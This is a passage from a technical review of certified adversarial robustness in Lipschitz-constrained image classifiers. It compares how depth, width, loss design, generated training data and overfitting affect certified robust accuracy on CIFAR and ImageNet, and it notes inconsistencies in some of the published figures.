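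| Parameters (approximate) | Depth at width 2,048 | Clean accuracy | CRA | Width at depth 32 | Clean accuracy | CRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 million | 8 | 30.7% | 22.4% | 1,024 | 40.5% | 22.9% |
| 128 million | 16 | 43.5% | 24.7% | 1,456 | 43.5% | 24.5% |
| 256 million | 32 | 45.8% | 26.2% | 2,048 | 45.8% | 26.2% |
| 512 million | 64 | 47.0% | 26.9% | 2,896 | 48.5% | 28.2% |
| 1 billion | 128 | 47.5% | 26.8% | 4,096 | 51.7% | 30.0% |

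Increasing the number of parameters sixteenfold raised CRA by 4.4 points when done through depth and by 7.1 points when done through width. The two were about equally effective up to 256 million parameters, but width was more effective beyond that. The first three doublings of depth added 2.3, 1.5 and 0.7 points, and the fourth lowered CRA by 0.1. Each doubling of parameters through width added between 1.6 and 2.0 points, with no sign of slowing.

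Some of the early gain from depth may be specific to LipNeXt, because its information moves by at most one position per block. If LipNeXt keeps LiResNet's 16-by-16 grid, the most distant positions are 16 steps apart even with wrap-around. In an 8-block network, information from two such positions can meet only in the last block, halfway between them. Adding blocks gives the network more layers to process the combined information.

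The clean accuracy of 30.7% at depth 8 looks wrong. It is only 8 points above CRA, while the difference in every other row is 17 to 22 points. The 32-block network of the same size has nearly the same CRA and a clean accuracy of 40.5%. A misprint or an unusual training run could explain the low clean accuracy. The CRA of 22.4% fits the rest of the series, so the doubtful clean accuracy does not affect the comparison of certificates.

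A more serious inconsistency concerns the deepest network. In a third series, Hu and colleagues varied depth and width while keeping the total at a billion parameters.

| Depth | Width | Clean accuracy | CRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8,192 | 49.5% | 28.6% |
| 16 | 5,792 | 50.4% | 29.2% |
| 32 | 4,096 | 51.7% | 30.0% |
| 64 | 2,896 | 51.2% | 29.6% |
| 128 | 2,048 | 50.1% | 28.9% |

The last row describes the same configuration as the deepest network in the depth series, with 128 blocks and a width of 2,048, but its CRA is 28.9% in this row and 26.8% in the depth series. The paper does not explain the difference, and the evidence for a plateau at width 2,048 depends on which figure is right. If it is 26.8%, depth stopped helping at 64 blocks. If it is 28.9%, going from 64 to 128 blocks added two points, and the total gain from depth was 6.5 points instead of 4.4.

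The advantage of moderate depth at a fixed size is better supported, because it holds with either figure. Among billion-parameter networks with 8 to 128 blocks, 32 blocks did best, but CRA varied by only 1.4 points, and 64 blocks came within 0.4 points of the best result. Hu and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars, and two figures for one configuration differ by two points, so there is reason to be cautious about differences this small.

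The paper reports "non-saturating gains with increasing model size". Its figures support this for width over the range tested. On all 1,000 ImageNet classes, widening a 32-block network from one to two billion parameters raised CRA from 21.1% to 22.4% at radius 1, and from 40.3% to 41.2% at 36/255. The claim is much weaker for depth. The gains shrank with each doubling up to 64 blocks, and beyond that the paper's figures are inconsistent.

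## How much of the plateau comes from loss, capacity and data?

LiResNet and LipNeXt train stably at depths where plain convolutional networks fail, yet their gains from depth still shrink. The loss, the number of parameters and the amount of data could also limit certified accuracy, even when training goes well. Several experiments changed one of these at a fixed depth, and many of them raised CRA by more than LiResNet gained from six times as many blocks.

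### Temperature and offset

A Lipschitz limit does not by itself reduce accuracy. Dividing a network's scores by its Lipschitz constant makes it 1-Lipschitz without changing its predictions (Béthune, Boissin and colleagues, 2021, *Pay attention to your loss*). The same paper reports training a 1-Lipschitz network to 99.96% accuracy on CIFAR-100 with random labels, which the network could only memorise.

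Cross-entropy, however, does depend on the scale of the scores. With two classes, let s be the score in favour of the correct class, negative if the network is wrong. The loss is

log(1 + exp(−τs)),

where τ is the temperature, 1 by default. An ordinary network can keep lowering this loss by scaling up its scores. A 1-Lipschitz network cannot, so τ determines which images matter most in training. Take an image with a score of 0.2, which certifies a radius of 0.2. At τ = 1, the loss pulls on its score 90% as hard as on the score of an image at the decision boundary, so much of the training goes into margins that are already wide enough. At τ = 50, the figure is below 0.01%, and training concentrates on images that are misclassified or close to the boundary.

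A high temperature therefore favours accuracy and a low one favours margin. As τ approaches zero, the loss becomes linear, and training maximises the average score, with misclassified images counting as negative. Béthune and colleagues prove that, for some pairs of classes that do not overlap, the function that maximises this average misclassifies almost half the inputs. With a well-chosen temperature or margin, however, a 1-Lipschitz network of only 0.4 million parameters reached 88.2% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10.

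An offset in the loss sets the target margin more directly. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) uses a cross-entropy loss that subtracts a constant, usually 1/4, from the correct class's score before comparing it with the others. In a 1-Lipschitz network, an offset of 1/4 corresponds to an L2 radius of 0.18 (1/4 divided by √2), a little above the standard 36/255.

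They also showed that changing the loss alone can greatly change a network's clean accuracy and CRA. In one experiment, they divided the scores by their standard deviation plus a constant t. At t = 0, doubling every score leaves the loss unchanged, so training does not push the margins wider. The network reached 93.2% clean accuracy but zero CRA. At t = 0.1, the same architecture reached 76.8% clean accuracy and 61.7% CRA.

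The 2018 penalty had no separate temperature, but its weight λ had a similar effect. A larger λ leads to a smaller Lipschitz constant. If the constant halves while the certified radii stay the same, the scores also halve, which changes the cross-entropy exactly as halving τ would. Part of the poor fit that Huster and colleagues saw may therefore come from the loss.

### Losses that account for the certified radius

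Losch, Stutz and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robust Models with Slack Control and Large Lipschitz Constants*, remove the dependence on scale. With two classes, they apply cross-entropy to

(r − ε) / σ, where r is the score divided by the Lipschitz bound K.

Here r is the certified radius, again negative for a misclassified image, and ε is the target. A large K does no harm as long as the scores grow with it. On CIFAR-10, an eight-layer network trained this way had a Lipschitz bound of 709 and a CRA of 61.3%, while the same network trained with the GloRo loss had a bound of 15.8 and a CRA of 58.4%.

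The width σ equals ε / log((1 − p)/p), where the user chooses p. Losch and colleagues call p the slack, meaning the tolerance for images inside the margin, not the looseness of a Lipschitz bound. Since 1/σ multiplies the radius, it acts as a temperature. At ε = 0.5, 1/σ is 9.2 for p = 0.01 and 4.4 for p = 0.1. They argue that earlier losses kept the equivalent of 1/σ too low and made decision boundaries too smooth, which reduced both clean and certified accuracy. When they raised p from 0.01 to 0.8 on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell from 80% to 68%, while CRA peaked at 61.9% at p = 0.4.

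The original GloRo loss pushes back only the closest rival class of each image, but that class keeps changing during training, a problem that grows with the number of classes. EMMA, the loss used to train LiResNet and LipNeXt, addresses this. *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (Hu, Zou and colleagues, 2023), a later version of *Scaling in Depth*, reports that early in training the closest rival differed from one epoch to the next for more than 30% of images on TinyImageNet, compared with about 10% on CIFAR-10.

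EMMA raises the scores of all incorrect classes at once. To the score of class i, it adds r_i times the Lipschitz bound for the difference between that score and the correct class's score. Here r_i is the radius currently certified against class i, clipped to the range [0, ε]. Until the radius reaches ε, this makes the two scores equal, so the image keeps contributing to the loss. The cap resembles the one in Lipschitz-margin training, except that each incorrect class has its own.

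The table compares CRA at 36/255 before and after a change of loss, with the architecture fixed.

| Network | Dataset | Earlier loss | New loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7-layer convolutional | CIFAR-10 | 59.6% | 61.4% (Losch) |
| 20-layer SOC | CIFAR-10 | 62.6% | 64.2% (Losch) |
| 20-layer SOC | TinyImageNet | 21.0% | 26.0% (Losch) |
| 85-layer CPL | CIFAR-100 | 33.4% | 36.3% (Losch) |
| 85-layer SLL | CIFAR-10 | 65.8% | 65.5% (Losch) |
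| LiResNet | CIFAR-10 | 66.2% | 66.3% (EMMA) |
| LiResNet | TinyImageNet | 28.8% | 30.3% (EMMA) |

SLL gained nothing from changing the loss on CIFAR-10, probably because its original training already used a cross-entropy with an offset. Some published differences between layer designs may therefore be differences between losses. For example, at a radius of 108/255 on CIFAR-100, CPL had a CRA of 12.6% and SLL 23.3%, but changing only the loss raised CPL to 21.5%.

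It is less clear whether a better loss makes depth more useful. With its original loss, SOC did slightly better on TinyImageNet with 10 layers than with 20 (21.5% against 21.0%). Losch and colleagues report results with the new loss only for 20 layers, so the five-point gain could be just as large in the shallower network.

BRONet introduced another loss, logit annealing, which reduces an image's influence as its margin grows so that training can widen the margins of more images. BRONet also introduced new orthogonal layers, so its overall results do not show how much the loss contributed.

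### Does robust fitting need more parameters?

Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke gave the best-known argument that robust networks need to be larger in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021). Under their assumptions about the data, if a network with p parameters fits n training points in d dimensions with error below the level of the label noise, its Lipschitz constant must be at least roughly √(nd/p). Fitting the points smoothly therefore takes about nd parameters, though about n can be enough to fit them at all.

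CIFAR-10 has 50,000 images of 3,072 values each, so nd is about 154 million, which is more than the number of parameters in most networks in this literature. But images vary in far fewer independent ways than they have pixels. Prach and Lampert use the distances between neighbouring images to estimate an intrinsic dimension of about 28 for CIFAR-10. If that is the relevant number, nd falls to 1.4 million, and many of these networks have more parameters than that. The law also applies to the total number of parameters, regardless of where they are in the network, so it gives no reason to prefer depth to width.

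Leino (2023), in *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification*, identifies a further need for capacity created by the certificate itself. Networks with ReLU or MinMax are piecewise linear, so the points where the score has a given value form flat pieces joined at edges, but the points at a given distance from a corner of the decision boundary form a curve.

For example, let one class occupy the region where all d inputs are positive, and let the score be the smallest input. This function is 1-Lipschitz. At the point where every input equals −a, the score is −a, so the certified radius is a. The nearest point on the class boundary is the origin, which is a√d away. With two inputs the certificate is 29% too small, and with 100 inputs it is a tenth of the true distance.

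A network can reduce this loss by approximating the curve with many small flat pieces, but that takes extra units. Leino also proves that the problem disappears without piecewise linearity. For any decision boundary that a Lipschitz function can produce, some Lipschitz function has the same boundary and certifies every robust point, provided its Lipschitz bound is tight. Leino therefore suggests smooth activations, and warns that adding capacity instead could make robustness generalise less well to new images. The theorem does not establish how many images lie opposite sharp corners, so the size of the effect on real classifiers remains unknown.

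### Large dense layers at the end of the network

Experiments on capacity suggest that where parameters are added matters. In *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness*, Hu, Leino and colleagues (2023) started from a LiResNet with 12 blocks and 512 channels and changed it step by step. They suspected that stacking more of the same blocks compounds the looseness of the bound, so they added fully connected layers with 2,048 units each after the convolutions. The table gives CRA at 36/255 after each change.

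| Change | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| LiResNet trained with generated images | 70.0% | 41.5% |
| Add 8 dense layers | 73.4% | 43.6% |
| Orthogonalise the dense layers already in LiResNet | 74.5% | 44.9% |
| Replace the 8 added layers with orthogonal ones | 75.6% | 46.5% |
| Improve the generated images and use more of them | 78.1% | 50.1% |

Adding the dense layers and making them orthogonal raised CRA by 5.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 5.0 on CIFAR-100, more than any other change. Eight blocks that mix information between image positions changed CRA by 0.2 and −0.3 points. Going from 8 to 16 dense layers added only 0.3 and 0.4.

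The orthogonal layers apply the Gram–Schmidt process to I + V, where V holds the free weights. This process turns the rows of a matrix into perpendicular vectors of length 1, so the layer nearly copies its input when V is small. Hu and colleagues compute the result with a Cholesky decomposition. An epoch took 32.4 seconds with this method and 51.2 with the matrix exponential, and both reached the same CRA on CIFAR-10. Ordinary dense layers under the GloRo loss, with the rest of the final network unchanged, were 1.1 points worse on CIFAR-10 and 1.9 on CIFAR-100. Hu and colleagues attribute this to slow training, since large dense matrices need more power iterations to give a reliable gradient towards orthogonality.

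Eight such layers add about 34 million weights to the original LiResNet's 49 million. They also make the network deeper, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of depth from that of capacity. The small gain from the next eight layers suggests that depth was not the main source of the benefit.

Dense layers probably also explain some results that appear to come from a good layer design. The largest SLL network has 236 million parameters, many of them in wide dense layers. When Hu, Zou and colleagues put SLL layers into their 12-block, 512-channel architecture, CRA on CIFAR-10 was only 59.5%.

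### Generated images

Diffusion models, which learn to produce images by removing noise, can generate extra training images. These images raised the 12-block LiResNet's CRA by about three points on each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. On ImageNet at 36/255, they raised BRONet's CRA from 37.6% to 40.7%, according to figures collected in the LipNeXt paper.

The effect was much larger in the network with dense layers. The next table combines results from the two papers by Hu's group, so small differences in training may affect the comparison.

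| Dataset | Network | No generated images | Original generator | Improved generated data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | LiResNet | 66.9% | 70.0% | – |
| CIFAR-10 | LiResNet with orthogonal dense layers | 69.2% | 75.6% | 78.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | LiResNet | 38.3% | 41.5% | – |
| CIFAR-100 | LiResNet with orthogonal dense layers | 39.0% | 46.5% | 50.1% |

The dense layers add 2.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.7 on CIFAR-100 without generated images, and 5.6 and 5.0 with them. The benefits of capacity and data seem to depend on each other, so an experiment that increases only one can underestimate both.

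The improved data came from a better generator, a filter that removed the 20% of images least likely to match their labels, and batches with three generated images for every real one. The filter adds some outside information because its classifier was pretrained on 940 million other images. It made little difference on CIFAR-10 but added about one point on CIFAR-100.

Training on generated images alone gave a CRA of 75.4% on CIFAR-10, compared with 69.2% for real images alone. Hu, Leino and colleagues suggest that generated images help because they are easier to classify, so the network uses less of its capacity on unusual images near the boundary. The larger number of images could also explain much of the gain, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

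Thomas Altstidl and colleagues studied how to scale this approach in *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) and found that generated data helped most where a network had done much better on its training images than on test images. This suggests that certified networks don't always underfit.

### What is a doubling of the data worth?

Prach and Lampert measured the effect of real data by training on subsets of CIFAR-10. Each time they halved the dataset, they doubled the number of epochs to keep the computation constant. Each doubling of the data raised CRA by about five points. More computation on the same data helped much less. A convolutional network and a fully connected one did about equally well after long training, although convolutions normally have a large advantage on images.

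The gain continued with generated images but eventually shrank when the network stayed the same size. Adding a million generated images makes CIFAR-10 about 21 times larger, which is 4.4 doublings. If each doubling added five points, CRA would rise by 22 points. The network with dense layers gained 8.9 points, or about two per doubling.

Prach and Lampert construct a classification problem to explain why robustness needs so much data. Every input feature but one is +1 or −1, and an arbitrary rule assigns a label to each combination of these features. The remaining feature is tiny, but its sign always matches the label. An ordinary classifier can use that sign alone, but a small perturbation erases it, so a robust classifier must learn the arbitrary rule from examples. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of features.

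CIFAR-10 has a milder version of this property. Prach and Lampert split the images into principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. The components after the first 512 contain 2% of the variance in total. Using only these later components, an ordinary network reached 85% test accuracy, while a 1-Lipschitz network had a CRA of 9%, no better than guessing. The first 16 components contain 72% of the variance, but even an ordinary network using only those reached just 43% test accuracy. Much of the information that helps a classifier generalise on CIFAR-10 therefore varies too little between images for a robust classifier to use.

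### Underfitting or overfitting?

Huster and colleagues diagnosed underfitting in 2018. In 2023, Hu, Leino and colleagues still described Lipschitz networks as unable to overfit even small datasets, and reported that LiResNet lacked the capacity to overfit CIFAR-10.

Prach and Lampert contradict this. They trained 1-Lipschitz networks on CIFAR-10 for 3,000 epochs, without the usual data augmentation and with an offset of √2, which corresponds to a radius of 1. An eight-layer fully connected network certified nearly all the training images at that radius but did much worse on test images. Even with the usual augmentation and the smaller offset, at a radius of 36/255 a convolutional network had a CRA of 93% on training images and 62% on test images.

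The LipNeXt results also point to overfitting. Hu and colleagues report that enlarging the network beyond a certain size without extra data raised clean accuracy but lowered CRA. Their CIFAR-10 results show the start of this pattern. Increasing the network from 64 to 256 million parameters raised clean accuracy from 81.5% to 85.0% and CRA at 36/255 from 71.2% to 73.2%, but CRA at 108/255 fell from 45.9% to 43.3%. With generated images, a further increase to 512 million parameters raised CRA at every radius.

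Hu and colleagues call this robust overfitting, in which robustness keeps improving on the training images while it gets worse on test images. They give no certification results for the training images to confirm it, and a shift from margin towards accuracy would produce similar results. The same enlargement raised CRA at all three radii on CIFAR-100, which has a tenth as many images per class, so a shortage of images is probably not the only cause. The recovery with generated data is better evidence for overfitting.

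The two diagnoses can both be right, because they concern different networks and training methods. Béthune and colleagues varied the temperature and the amount of CIFAR-10 data together. At low temperatures, training and test accuracy stayed close but levelled off early. At high temperatures, the network fitted the training images better but needed more of them to close the gap between training and test accuracy. Huster and colleagues' small ReLU networks, under a strong penalty, resemble the low-temperature case. Later networks preserve gradients, have far more parameters and use losses that reward fitting, so a lack of data can become the greater limit. Prach and Lampert add that their networks have enough capacity only for the current amount of data, and they expect larger networks to help again with far more images.

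### Which experiments isolate depth?

To measure the effect of depth alone, an experiment has to hold loss, parameters and data fixed. Few do.

| Experiment | Depth | Parameters | Loss | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC and BCOP, 5 to 40 layers | varies | grow with depth | fixed | fixed |
| LiResNet, 6 to 36 blocks | varies | grow with depth | fixed | fixed |
| LipNeXt at width 2,048 | varies | grow with depth | fixed | fixed |
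| LipNeXt at one billion parameters | varies | fixed | fixed | fixed |
| 8 or 16 dense layers | varies | grow with depth | fixed | fixed |
| Losch and colleagues' change of loss | fixed | fixed | varies | fixed |
| Prach and Lampert's subsets of CIFAR-10 | fixed | fixed | fixed | varies |

Only the LipNeXt series at one billion parameters separates the effect of depth from that of capacity, and depth made little difference in that series. None of these experiments varies depth and the amount of data together. The dense layers added more than twice as much CRA when the network was also trained on generated images, so the depth at which gains stop could be different with a larger training set.
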